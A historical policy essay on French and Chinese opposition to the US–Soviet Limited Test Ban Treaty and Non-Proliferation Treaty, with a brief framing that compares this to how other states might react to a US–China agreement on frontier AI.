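# French and Chinese opposition to US–Soviet nuclear treaties, and what it suggests about a US–China agreement on AI

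## The two treaties and what they asked of each state

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated two treaties that still shape the rules on nuclear weapons. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 (LTBT, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the Moscow Treaty) banned nuclear explosions everywhere but underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) let five countries keep nuclear weapons and required every other member to do without them. Most of the world joined both treaties, but France under Charles de Gaulle and China under Mao Zedong joined neither. The two countries joined the NPT only in 1992 and have never signed the LTBT, although France last tested in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, according to the United Nations.

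French and Chinese officials accused the superpowers of building a condominium, or joint rule, over nuclear matters that also concerned other states. They argued that Washington and Moscow had written the treaties to keep their lead, and that other states would carry most of the obligations and have little say in the terms.

If the United States and China agreed on rules for frontier AI (the most capable AI models and the computing power needed to build them) and then asked other countries to accept them, both would invite the charge that France and China once made against the United States and the Soviet Union.

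### Why a weapons programme needs tests

Designers can calculate a great deal about a bomb, but a test is how they find out whether it works and what its yield is, meaning the energy it releases, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024) explains in a fact sheet. Tests are a key step for a newcomer and also for a country upgrading an existing arsenal, according to the CTBTO's *Ending Nuclear Test Explosions*. (The CTBTO is the organisation behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions and is not yet in force.)

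A halt to testing most restricts the states that have tested least. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a history based on declassified American records, counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. The two superpowers tested more than 200 more weapons in 1961 and 1962. France did not test its first device until 13 February 1960. China had not yet tested one when the LTBT opened for signature, and first did so on 16 October 1964.

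Testing in the open air costs less than testing underground, but it spreads radioactive debris, or fallout, over people downwind. In 1954 an American device tested at Bikini atoll in the Pacific exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double what was predicted. The fallout sickened nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 American government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.

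If engineers bury a nuclear device deep enough, the ground can contain the debris. From a distance, however, the explosion looks much like an earthquake, which makes a ban hard to police. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect air tests as small as one kiloton (the equivalent of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. About three quarters of all nuclear tests (1,517) took place underground, according to the CTBTO's *Frequently asked questions*.

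### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The three nuclear powers set out to ban every kind of test. They stopped testing in late 1958 and opened talks in Geneva, where they disagreed mainly over inspection. American negotiators wanted teams to visit the sites of tremors on Soviet territory that might be nuclear tests. They first asked for 20 visits a year and later came down to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three at most and suspected the inspectors would be spies. He resumed testing in September 1961.

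On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told Averell Harriman, the American envoy in Moscow, that he would no longer accept any inspections. The U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* records that Harriman and his British colleague Lord Hailsham replied that they would prefer a complete ban but could accept one that covered three environments without inspection. According to the JFK Library, leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. The delegations initialled the text on 25 July, foreign ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August, and it entered into force on 10 October 1963. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1964) lists dozens of other governments that had signed the London copy by then, including India, Israel, Japan, Pakistan and West Germany.

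The Centre for International Law's *1963 Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963) sets out the treaty's five articles in two pages. Article I forbids any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It forbids an underground explosion only if debris crosses the testing state's borders. Parties also must not encourage or take part in a forbidden explosion anywhere. The United States could therefore no longer help an ally test in the atmosphere, even if that ally had not signed the treaty.

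Under Article II, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference to consider it. An amendment passes only with a majority that includes all three "Original Parties", the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, so each of them has a veto. In 1988 six countries proposed turning the LTBT into a ban on all tests, and enough parties backed them to force a conference in January 1991. The United States made clear to all attendees that it would block the change, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a State Department narrative.

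The Soviet draft had listed France as an original signatory, but Khrushchev agreed to remove it once Harriman had accepted that France should join after the others had concluded the treaty. Under the final text the original signatories have the veto, so France could join only as an ordinary member.

Article III opens that membership to every state. A state that misses the signing period can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Article IV sets no end date, but it lets a party leave on three months' notice if the party decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

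### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT took longer to negotiate and involved more governments, at least formally. It grew out of an Irish resolution that the UN General Assembly approved unanimously in 1961, under which nuclear states would not hand over control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. Most of the negotiations took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC). Washington and Moscow had agreed between themselves to create the committee in 1961, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a formerly secret internal history. It had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight nonaligned ones, including India, Mexico and Sweden. The American and Soviet representatives co-chaired it. France left its NATO seat empty because de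 Gaulle considered the committee a propaganda exercise, and China was not invited.

Each superpower submitted a draft, the Americans on 17 August 1965 and the Soviets on 24 September. They disagreed mainly about West Germany. Washington wanted to keep open the option of a multilateral force, a nuclear fleet that NATO allies would run together, and Moscow wanted a treaty that ruled it out. The Americans gave way in the autumn of 1966. The two governments then settled Articles I and II, the core of the treaty, and would not let anyone reopen them.

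On 24 August 1967 the American and Soviet co-chairmen tabled separate but identical drafts. Moscow had declined to present a joint document, apparently because it found the treaty embarrassing to table during that summer's crisis in the Middle East. Both drafts left Article III, on inspection, blank because the superpowers had not yet agreed on it. Canada, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Poland supported the draft without reservations, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters*, and a number of other members proposed amendments.

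At an informal meeting in November 1967, the Romanian delegate complained that there had been no dialogue, and a Swedish representative later told the Americans of deep and growing resentment among the nonaligned states. The American and Soviet co-chairmen presented a complete text on 18 January 1968, which included some of the requested changes. In March they drew up a report to the General Assembly, which the two of them would send "in the name of" the committee, according to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968).

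Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty in the UN General Assembly, and 21 states, including France, abstained, according to a list printed that year by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections. Mao's government had no seat at the United Nations, so it could not vote. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, according to the U.S. Department of State.

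The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. The first four articles set out most of each class's obligations and benefits.

- **Article I:** nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone at all, and may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
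- **Article II:** non-nuclear-weapon states may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- **Article III:** non-nuclear-weapon states must accept IAEA safeguards, meaning checks that nobody is diverting material to weapons, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though Washington and London offered to open their civil plants voluntarily.
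- **Article IV:** every party has an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and all undertake to help with the exchange of equipment and knowledge.

In return, the nuclear-weapon states made only a weak commitment, in Article VI. Each party undertakes to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament. Mexico had proposed naming specific measures, including a ban on all tests, an end to the manufacture of weapons and the liquidation of stockpiles. Both co-chairmen thought a list undesirable, and the final text has neither a list nor a deadline. In June 1967 Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, acknowledged to his American counterpart, Dean Rusk, that the treaty was discriminatory. He thought this was inherent in it and that they should simply admit it.

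In the spring of 1967, after protests from many non-nuclear governments, the American co-chairman proposed dropping the nuclear powers' veto over amendments, but the Soviet co-chairman insisted on keeping it. A British compromise became Article VIII, which requires an amendment to win a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member of the IAEA's Board of Governors. It also provides for a conference after five years to review how the treaty is working.

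Article X repeats the LTBT's withdrawal clause and adds that a withdrawing state must notify the UN Security Council and give its reasons. It also limits the treaty's first term to 25 years. The superpowers' 1967 draft had no time limit, and Italy, Japan and others objected to binding themselves permanently. After 25 years the parties were to decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty, and in May 1995 they made it permanent.

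Article IX separates the two classes by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. In April 1967 the Soviets had suggested using the day the treaty opened for signature instead, which would have let a country qualify if it could build a bomb quickly enough. The final date was already eighteen months past when the treaty was signed, so no country could still qualify by building a bomb.

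France had tested a nuclear weapon almost seven years before the treaty's cutoff date, and China a little over two years before it. Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, counted five countries that possessed nuclear weapons. The treaty therefore included both holdouts (states that refuse an agreement despite having the means to matter) in the privileged group from the start.

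### What each state stood to lose

| State | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No more open-air tests, after a long series of them; underground tests continue; veto over amendments | No transfer of weapons to allies, so no NATO nuclear fleet; no compulsory inspection; veto over amendments |
| Soviet Union | As for the United States; no foreign inspectors on its soil | No transfer of weapons to allies; no compulsory inspection; veto over amendments |
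| France | All tests underground, at greater expense, three years after its first explosion; no veto | Keeps its weapons; no transfers; no compulsory inspection; a veto if it joins |
| China | Even its first test underground; no veto | As for France |
| State without weapons | No open-air tests, which few such states had in prospect; no veto | No weapons; compulsory inspection; help with civil nuclear power; a veto only while on the IAEA board |

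The burden of the LTBT fell on countries that were still learning to build nuclear weapons, and would have fallen hardest on China, whereas the burden of the NPT fell on countries that had no nuclear weapons. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), an internal note of 3 April, contrasts the NPT with the LTBT on this point: non-nuclear states would be "practically the only ones, this time, to undertake commitments".

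The two treaties offered France and China very different terms. Signing the LTBT would have hampered their weapons programmes at an early stage. The NPT would have required them to promise not to pass weapons on, accept some limits on nuclear exports and take on a vague duty to negotiate. In return, they would have gained legal standing as nuclear powers and a veto, which the LTBT could never give them. A government that looked only at its own arsenal might well have refused the test ban and signed the NPT. France and China refused both treaties, which is some reason to take their complaint about condominium seriously and not merely as cover for unfinished test programmes.

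## France's case against a two-power order

De Gaulle had most of his argument ready before there was a treaty for France to refuse. On 11 April 1961 a reporter asked him whether France would keep building atomic weapons and testing them in the Sahara. The Americans, the British and the Soviets had paused their tests at the time. De Gaulle (1961), in *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle*, replied that they no longer needed tests, because earlier ones had given both sides the means to destroy the whole world. He said they were now competing over the missiles and aircraft that would carry the bombs. As far as he knew, no state had broken off relations with Washington, Moscow or London over this, and the United Nations had never called on them to destroy their weapons. France had carried out three tests and the others at least 120, yet the outcry was against "France, and France alone".

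He was wrong that the others had finished testing. The superpowers ran large test series in 1961 and 1962, which suggests that they still had something to learn. By the summer of 1963 they had the results, and his argument was much stronger.

### The case against the test ban

De Gaulle responded to the LTBT at a press conference on 29 July 1963, four days after the negotiators initialled it. He said he found it satisfactory that three governments were stopping some of their tests, but complained that they had left everything else as it was. "None of the signers has renounced the use of atomic weapons," the Michigan Daily (1963) quoted him as saying. In the translation that Time's *Cold War* printed, he added that the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us".

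Ten weeks later the French foreign ministry turned this into a brief for every French embassy, *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963). The ministry wrote that the treaty did not provide for destroying, limiting or inspecting any category of weapon. The nuclear powers could go on improving their weapons through underground tests, and could keep and even enlarge their stocks. The ministry noted that the Americans admitted to having "tens of thousands" of warheads, and that Kennedy had said he would maintain test bases such as Johnston Island in case he needed them again.

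This reading of the treaty is accurate, since none of its five articles covers stockpiles or missiles. But the officials gave no weight to the fact that the treaty would stop three powers from spreading fallout. They discussed fallout only to defend the tests France was planning in the Pacific.

French officials also held that the treaty did harm by fixing the gap between the leading nuclear powers and the countries behind them. This was a stronger reason to stay out than the treaty's uselessness. The circular is muddled on this point. It says the treaty would freeze American and Soviet armaments at their present level, one sentence after pointing out that both countries could add to them. *Position française sur le désarmement*, an internal French Foreign Ministry note of 21 March 1963, is clearer. It argues that a halt to tests would favour powers already well supplied with nuclear weapons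 over those that had only recently acquired the bomb.

According to the circular, the Russians and Americans had run so many tests that they had enough weapons to give up atmospheric testing without any danger to their security. France had no such stock, so the same promise would have been a far greater sacrifice. Lord Home, the British foreign secretary, came close to conceding the point. He said he had expected France to refuse because it was "a long way behind" the three nuclear powers and de Gaulle had always made it clear that he wanted a French bomb.

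Dozens of governments were meanwhile waiting to sign, which made France look isolated. De Gaulle said that many of them had agreed because they had no means of testing. In the wording of Time's *France*, it was "a little bit like asking someone not to swim across the Channel". The gibe was mostly fair, since none of the 28 early signatories listed in Time's *Cold War* had nuclear weapons, and the magazine expected that all but a few never would.

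But the handful matters, because some of those countries might well have been able to build a bomb. Israel was on the list, and the magazine noted that it was working on one. *A project that, in its letter if not its spirit*, by the historian Jonathan Hunt, summarises a 1967 memorandum by Francis Perrin, the High Commissioner of France's atomic energy commission. Perrin named five countries whose progress suggested that nuclear weapons would spread further: India, Israel, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. At least four of the five had signed the LTBT by October 1963.

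### Independence and the memory of Yalta

De Gaulle would probably have wanted a French bomb even if the treaty had been a better one. France was a member of NATO and was protected by American nuclear weapons, but it relied on the United States to decide to use them, and de Gaulle did not think a country in that position was independent. His armed forces minister, Pierre Messmer, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that for de Gaulle national independence meant a country's command of its own forces, and that he believed this of other countries as well as France. At the July press conference, de Gaulle said that if France disbanded its *force de frappe*, the independent nuclear force it was starting to build, its security and independence "would never more belong to her". For much the same reason, as Time reported, he seemed unwilling to be indebted to America for the nuclear know-how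 that Kennedy was hinting he might offer.

Almost any country could make this argument. West Germany also depended on American weapons, and it was closer to the Soviet army. If France needed a bomb to be independent, it is hard to see why West Germany did not. The October circular gives a partial answer, stating that France could not stop a country that was determined and able to build a military atomic industry, and that only a limited number of countries had the technology and the money. This predicts how many countries would follow France, but it doesn't explain why West Germany should accept less than France had claimed for itself.

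De Gaulle used Yalta as his example of what happens when others decide. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin discussed the future of Europe there in February 1945, without France. De Gaulle brought it up in July 1963 because Moscow wanted a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He recalled "that lamentable conference" and complained that the "Anglo-Saxons" (the Americans and the British) were again negotiating with the Soviets "in the absence of the Europeans". He said France would not subscribe to an arrangement that others carried out "above her head". In *Europe and Its Role In World Affairs* (1964), he said that at the end of the war "only America and Russia had remained powers", while the defeated countries had surrendered unconditionally and Europe's victors lay in ruins.

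Yalta is a better comparison for the non-aggression pact than for the test ban, because the pact, which the two alliances never concluded, would have directly concerned the division of Europe. De Gaulle could also call the Europeans absent only by excluding Britain from Europe, since a British minister had negotiated in Moscow beside Harriman. He did have some grounds for treating Britain as a lesser partner. *Presidential Question Marks*, The Spectator's comment on the press conference, agreed that only America and the Soviet Union could wipe out civilisation and put Britain's deterrent in the "same minor class" that France was trying to enter.

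The Limited Test Ban Treaty also gave de Gaulle a grievance of his own, because Harriman and Khrushchev had agreed to leave France off the list of original signatories. This mattered far less than the fate of Poland, but it was another case of two governments deciding the standing of a third.

### Delivery vehicles first

De Gaulle's counter-proposal was a conference of the four nuclear powers before the end of 1963 to discuss practical measures, such as dismantling the missiles and aircraft that deliver nuclear weapons. A French delegate had already put the idea to the United Nations in October 1959.

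The note of March 1963 explains why France wanted to start with delivery vehicles rather than bombs. Inspectors could in theory still monitor the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, but they could no longer account for existing stocks. A government could fairly easily hide a few tonnes and gain a decisive advantage, and even a large cut would leave enough to devastate immense territories. Delivery vehicles were still easier to inspect, but the officials warned that inspection would become less and less reliable as missiles such as the American Polaris and Minuteman grew more numerous and mobile.

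The fullest version of the plan is two years older. Couve de Murville (1961), in *Télégramme de Maurice Couve de Murville à Hervé Alphand*, set it out for the French ambassador in Washington. Couve de Murville was de Gaulle's foreign minister, though he warned that so far the ideas committed only his officials. A first phase, lasting perhaps five or six years, would begin with three measures:

- a ban on putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit;
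- advance notice of launches of spacecraft and of certain rockets, with their launch sites and trajectories;
- agreed ceilings on the main delivery vehicles, including rockets, aircraft, surface ships and submarines.

Inspectors would visit air bases, launch sites, naval bases and factories from the start. Once all sides agreed that inspection was working, they could begin to reduce the number of bases and launch sites, and even ban the manufacture of some kinds of vehicle. France would not accept a halt to tests or weapons production unless the nuclear powers also converted a substantial part of their existing stocks to peaceful use.

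This was a serious arms control proposal, and the Americans were partly coming round to it. Couve de Murville noted with interest that they now favoured numerical limits on delivery vehicles in the first stage. On the day the NPT opened for signature in 1968, Washington and Moscow announced that they would negotiate limits on delivery systems, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *The treaty on the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), an internal note of 10 July. They had taken up part of the French agenda, but would negotiate it only with each other.

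France may not have expected anything to come of its plan. Time magazine wrote that de Gaulle knew it had virtually no chance in the foreseeable future, and the ministry's papers tend to support this. Couve de Murville told an embassy that the American talks with the Soviets would lead nowhere and that it was better to wait for better times. The next day he told the same embassy that the plan's second, more radical phase was desirable but unlikely. When the Soviets adopted a version of the French idea, they proposed scrapping every delivery vehicle at the outset and tied this to closing foreign bases. French officials replied that this had nothing to do with their own plan, which required the balance of forces to be maintained at every step.

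The plan also suited France's position. Hunt summarises a foreign ministry analysis from March 1960, two weeks after the first French test. Its author expected a "minor deterrent" of a few dozen bombs on vulnerable, short-range Mirage IV aircraft, and thought missiles able to threaten Moscow would take another eight to ten years. A test ban would have hurt France most. Limits on delivery vehicles would have hurt the other nuclear powers instead, because the superpowers had many vehicles and France lacked them more than anything else.

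In 1963 de Gaulle complained publicly that none of the signatories had renounced the use of nuclear weapons. But France had privately opposed even a narrower promise two years earlier. In the 1961 telegram, Couve de Murville told his ambassador that France did not favour an American idea for a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, because it could seriously affect Western strategy.

### The empty chair and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

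France left its seat on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee empty for reasons that de Gaulle had given Khrushchev in a letter of 30 June 1960. He wrote that disarmament problems needed a much smaller circle of countries, those "principally interested and technically competent". The French Foreign Ministry quoted the letter in its March 1963 note and added that large assemblies encouraged declarations and demagogic bidding more than serious negotiation. Its officials observed that a year of work in Geneva had produced nothing. The ministry wanted talks among the nuclear powers alone.

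France objected to a US–Soviet condominium, but it did not want every country to have a say. De Gaulle's preferred forum would have excluded India, Mexico and Sweden, which the superpowers' committee admitted. Hunt writes that French leaders believed, out of both pride and principle, that only the great powers should sit at the table. In his 1967 memorandum, Perrin thought it no accident that the five countries with nuclear weapons were also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. He wrote that the same deep reasons of geography and population had given them both roles.

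France had no seat at the negotiations that produced the NPT and told other governments from the start that it would not sign, but it followed the talks closely. In a confidential note of 3 April 1968, sent to its embassies before the UN debate, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs criticized the treaty almost article by article. The ministry described the American and Soviet effort to consolidate the existing balance "under their dual control" as the "most remarkable feature" of the negotiation and "the main reason for French reservations". It wrote that the treaty was no real measure of disarmament and would "consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalize discrimination between States".

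The note gives good evidence for the charge. In August 1967 Sweden proposed a draft inspection article that would have covered every state, including those with nuclear weapons. The Americans and Soviets, afraid of a debate, asked the committee not to discuss it. In January they surprised everyone with an inspection article of their own, which their partners had to accept as already settled. They turned down proposals from India and Sweden that would have made the treaty's survival depend on progress towards disarmament. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, said of the West German government that it would sign "whether it liked it or not".

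The same note contains a good objection to its own thesis. The non-nuclear states generally favoured the principle of non-proliferation, since most of them could not have built a bomb and stood to gain if their neighbours promised not to. It would be unusual for a condominium to have the support of most of the states under it. In their July note, French officials discounted this support, attributing part of the final majority to strong American and Soviet pressure. They described the last amendments as "more apparent than real" and thought that some delegations had used them as a pretext for giving in. Both accounts may be true of different countries. Twelve African states abstained in the committee, partly out of anger at the great powers over South West Africa (now Namibia), while other states had supported the draft from the beginning.

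Armand Bérard, the French ambassador to the United Nations, explained France's position to the General Assembly on 12 June 1968. He said the real issue was effective nuclear disarmament, so France would abstain and not sign the treaty. It would neither condemn the treaty nor advise others to join. But France, like other countries, did not want nuclear weapons to spread, and it would behave "exactly as the States which decide to adhere to it".

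The pledge barely constrained France, because the NPT placed few obligations on nuclear-weapon states. Bérard also made it without legal commitment, so France could abandon it without notice. France still withheld its consent to a text the two superpowers had written. The French Foreign Ministry recorded that the nuclear powers were pleased with the statement. It also believed that many non-nuclear delegations agreed with some of the French arguments but did not dare to make them, though this is the ministry's account of its own speech. France kept to this halfway position until President François Mitterrand reversed it in the early 1990s.

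### What officials wrote in private

Perrin had recommended almost exactly this course sixteen months earlier. According to Hunt, his memorandum of 28 February 1967 advised against signing the treaty. But he thought it "very important" that France publicly declare that it would not give nuclear weapons to countries without them or help them make any. He considered whether more nuclear states might convince the superpowers of the need to disarm, but the prospect of a large and hostile China with nuclear weapons left him pessimistic.

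His greater worry was West Germany. He argued that if the Germans got nuclear weapons, France would risk its "dominant political position" among the six members of the European Communities, and Cold War tensions in Europe would return. He even checked whether a Soviet proposal to protect non-nuclear states from nuclear attack would stop France from using its nuclear weapons against a German invasion backed by the United States, and concluded that it would not.

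This was an old concern. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspected civil nuclear material in its six member states, and in March 1960 Couve de Murville argued against removing some of its controls. Without them, he wrote, France would have to either give up on enforcing Germany's renunciation of atomic weapons or support other controls that would interfere with its own weapons programme. France had joined Euratom on the understanding that it would not impede French weapons, while West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make any on its territory. France therefore already benefited from an unequal arrangement within Western Europe, and it wanted to keep it.

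It is harder to say how far this explains French policy in 1968. Hunt takes the note of 3 April to show that French officials valued the NPT for making Germany's non-nuclear status an international obligation and deepening its dependence on France. But the note describes Germany's renunciation of nuclear weapons as the main Soviet aim, and does not state that France shared that aim. Perrin is much more explicit, but he was advising the government, and his paper does not record what ministers decided.

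The best test of French intentions came in March 1968, after Washington and Moscow had drafted a Security Council resolution to accompany the treaty. Under the resolution, the nuclear powers would offer some protection to non-nuclear states that were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. French foreign ministry lawyers strongly objected, writing that it introduced an ambiguous idea of a "threat of aggression" and was aimed at China. They feared that nuclear-armed members of the Council might use it to justify preventive war in the name of non-proliferation. They concluded that the resolution amounted to a revision of the UN Charter, in letter if not in spirit.

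France could have vetoed the resolution but let it through. No other permanent member was likely to block it, since three were sponsoring it and the fifth seat belonged to the government on Taiwan, which would welcome anything that Beijing opposed. A research note of 29 March set the case for a veto against the "downside" of defeating a project whose intention, if not its content, matched what most non-nuclear delegations wanted.

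Hunt calls this a golden opportunity to sabotage the non-proliferation campaign. He thinks the French passed it up because they hoped to see West Germany bound by the treaty and did not want to risk losing the American nuclear material their civil programme needed. The research note, as he summarises it, instead attributes the decision to respect for what the non-nuclear states wanted, or at least reluctance to be seen blocking it. A veto might not have stopped the NPT, since the resolution was a separate document and no state had a veto in the General Assembly, but a government that regarded the treaty as intolerable would surely have cast one.

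### Whether France meant it

According to Hunt, Perrin dismissed opposition to the NPT inside the French government as "an a posteriori justification" of the decision to build a bomb. The order of events supports him, since France wanted the weapon before it worked out its objections to the treaties. Jean Montalat, a Socialist deputy, reminded the Assemblée nationale that its defence committee had pressed for nuclear experiments in the last years of the Fourth Republic, before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958.

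The French may still have believed this argument even though it came late, because they made the same points to each other that they made to the public. The internal note of March 1963, written four months before the test ban, already contains the claim that a halt would lock in the leaders' advantage. The confidential note of April 1968 gives dual control as the main French objection, but it was a briefing for diplomats, so it may only show what they were supposed to say. That doubt hardly applies to the letter that Michel Debré, de Gaulle's former prime minister, sent him on 1 August 1968, since Debré had no audience to impress. He warned of "satellitism", an economic as well as political dependence that would come through "a takeover of French decision-making centers".

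The French case was therefore more incomplete than insincere. De Gaulle and his ministers believed that two powers were arranging the nuclear order to suit themselves, and they had good evidence. Inequality itself troubled them much less. They wanted fewer countries in the negotiations than the superpowers did, and some of them counted on West Germany staying below France. When Bérard told the General Assembly that the real issue was disarmament, he did not mention that France stood to gain from the treaty it was declining to sign.

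By abstaining, France benefited from most of its neighbours giving up the bomb without having to endorse the two governments that had brought this about. Debré came close to admitting this in his letter. He quoted de Gaulle's formula that France must be "a nation with free hands", then added that it was essential to understand the limits of present-day France, and therefore of its ambitions.

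## China's case against a nuclear monopoly

China distrusted nuclear treaties partly for a reason that France did not share. The Soviet Union, its ally, had promised to help it build a bomb and then backed out while negotiating with the Americans. Chinese leaders concluded that Moscow was bargaining away something that belonged to China, and they saw each later treaty as another such bargain.

### The promise of 1957

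On 15 October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to help China lay the foundations of a nuclear weapons programme. On 20 June 1959, by the Chinese account, Moscow "unilaterally tore up" the agreement and refused to hand over a sample atomic bomb or the technical data for making one. Sinha (1964), a director in India's foreign ministry, gives both dates in *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, so he had no reason to favour Beijing.

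Sinha lists three grounds for the break: Moscow was talking to Washington about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which limited the help it could give China; the socialist camp's weapons already protected China; and a premature attempt to build a bomb would weigh heavily on a backward economy. The Chinese objected most to the talks with Washington, because China had lost Soviet help for the sake of a superpower agreement that was still four years away. But Sinha does not rank the three grounds, so the talks may not have been the main cause of the break.

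While Moscow was considering a draft of the test ban, the Chinese government sent it a series of memoranda. It warned the Soviets not to "act for China in assuming the obligations" to give up making nuclear weapons, and said it would not tolerate a treaty meant to deprive the Chinese people of the right to make them. Although a treaty binds only the states that join it, China had some reason to fear this one. Moscow could promise Washington not to help China, and it could help make testing disreputable just before China was ready to test. In 1963 American officials also sounded out Khrushchev about China's programme.

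The Soviet government answered that China did not need its own bomb. In a statement that The Press reported in *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* (1963), it claimed that Chinese leaders could make their rude attacks only because Soviet power kept their country safe. A Chinese spokesman had already called this kind of claim chauvinistic. De Gaulle objected to American protection for much the same reason, but he worried about what an ally might fail to do in a future war, while the Chinese had already seen their ally go back on a written agreement.

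### The "big fraud" of 1963

The Chinese government responded publicly to the LTBT on 31 July 1963, six days after the negotiators initialled it. According to Taiwan Today, a hostile source from Taipei, it called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and accused the Soviet leaders of selling out their own people, the Chinese and the other communist countries. Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, explained the charge more patiently to a delegation of Kenyan nationalists on 5 September, as recorded in the Wilson Center's *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation (Excerpt)* (1963).

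Like de Gaulle, Zhou began by arguing that the nuclear powers had stopped testing in the atmosphere because the whole world opposed it and because they already had the essential data. He said they could still use nuclear weapons, test them underground, produce them, stockpile them and send them abroad. He added that the Americans had carried out three underground tests in the month since the signing, and had announced that they would move as much of their testing underground as they could.

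Zhou went further than de Gaulle and claimed that the treaty had made all this legitimate. China's ambassador in Warsaw told the American envoy the same thing, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*. Strictly speaking, the treaty legalised nothing, because whatever it did not ban had already been lawful. But Zhou was also describing a political effect. He said people all over the world used to protest against American testing, and now the governments that had signed could not. Even the Soviet Union, supposedly America's opponent, "didn't utter a word". Zhou was shrewd about Moscow in the summer of 1963 but too pessimistic about everyone else. In 1988, six countries used the treaty's amendment clause to try to turn it into a ban on all tests.

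Zhou told the Kenyans that countries that signed the treaty would have no right to possess nuclear weapons but would still be in danger of annihilation by them. This was legally wrong, because the treaty does not forbid owning nuclear weapons. It was closer to true in practice, because a poor country starting from nothing would have had to pay for an underground first test. The need to test underground mattered a great deal to China but hardly at all to Kenya, which was still a British colony.

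Zhou also argued that the monopoly shut out socialist countries but not American allies. He said the allies could still get weapons and data, because the Americans had offered France information that would spare it open-air tests and planned a multilateral force for NATO. Socialist countries could not, because the Soviet Union had taken on an obligation not to help them. Nothing in the treaty treats the two alliances differently, and the multilateral force was never created. But *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reports that when a journalist asked an American spokesman whether the treaty would let Washington give France nuclear weapons or secrets, he would say only that it dealt with testing in three environments. His answer suggests that Zhou had read the treaty correctly on this point. China was hurt because Washington was willing to consider helping an ally and Moscow no longer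 was.

The weakest part of Zhou's case was his claim that the treaty made nuclear war more likely. He reasoned that if the Americans did not mean to fight a nuclear war but would not agree to ban nuclear weapons, they could only be keeping them to blackmail countries that had none. He left out the obvious alternative, deterring the Soviet Union. But China had reason to feel threatened. The Society for Anglo-Chinese Understanding's *Nuclear Policy* (1967), a sympathetic statement published in London, reports that an American assistant secretary of state spoke in 1954 of keeping alive "a constant threat of military action" against China.

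### A ban on everything

The Chinese government did not just reject the treaty. On 2 August Zhou wrote to the world's heads of government with a counter-proposal, which Beijing's foreign-language weekly, Peking Review (1963), printed in full. All countries would promise not to use, make, test, stockpile, import or export nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and close every establishment that researched, tested or made them. A summit of all the world's governments would discuss this and four measures to be taken first:

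- dismantling all military bases on foreign soil and bringing home all nuclear weapons kept abroad;
- nuclear-weapon-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region that would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- an end to trade in nuclear weapons and in the technical data for making them;
- an end to all nuclear tests, including those underground.

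This is a strong criticism of the LTBT, because the three powers said they eventually wanted a complete test ban and China was offering to go straight to one. The offer would also have constrained China, at least on paper. A halt to all tests would have stopped its programme before the first explosion, and the third measure would have ruled out any new Soviet help.

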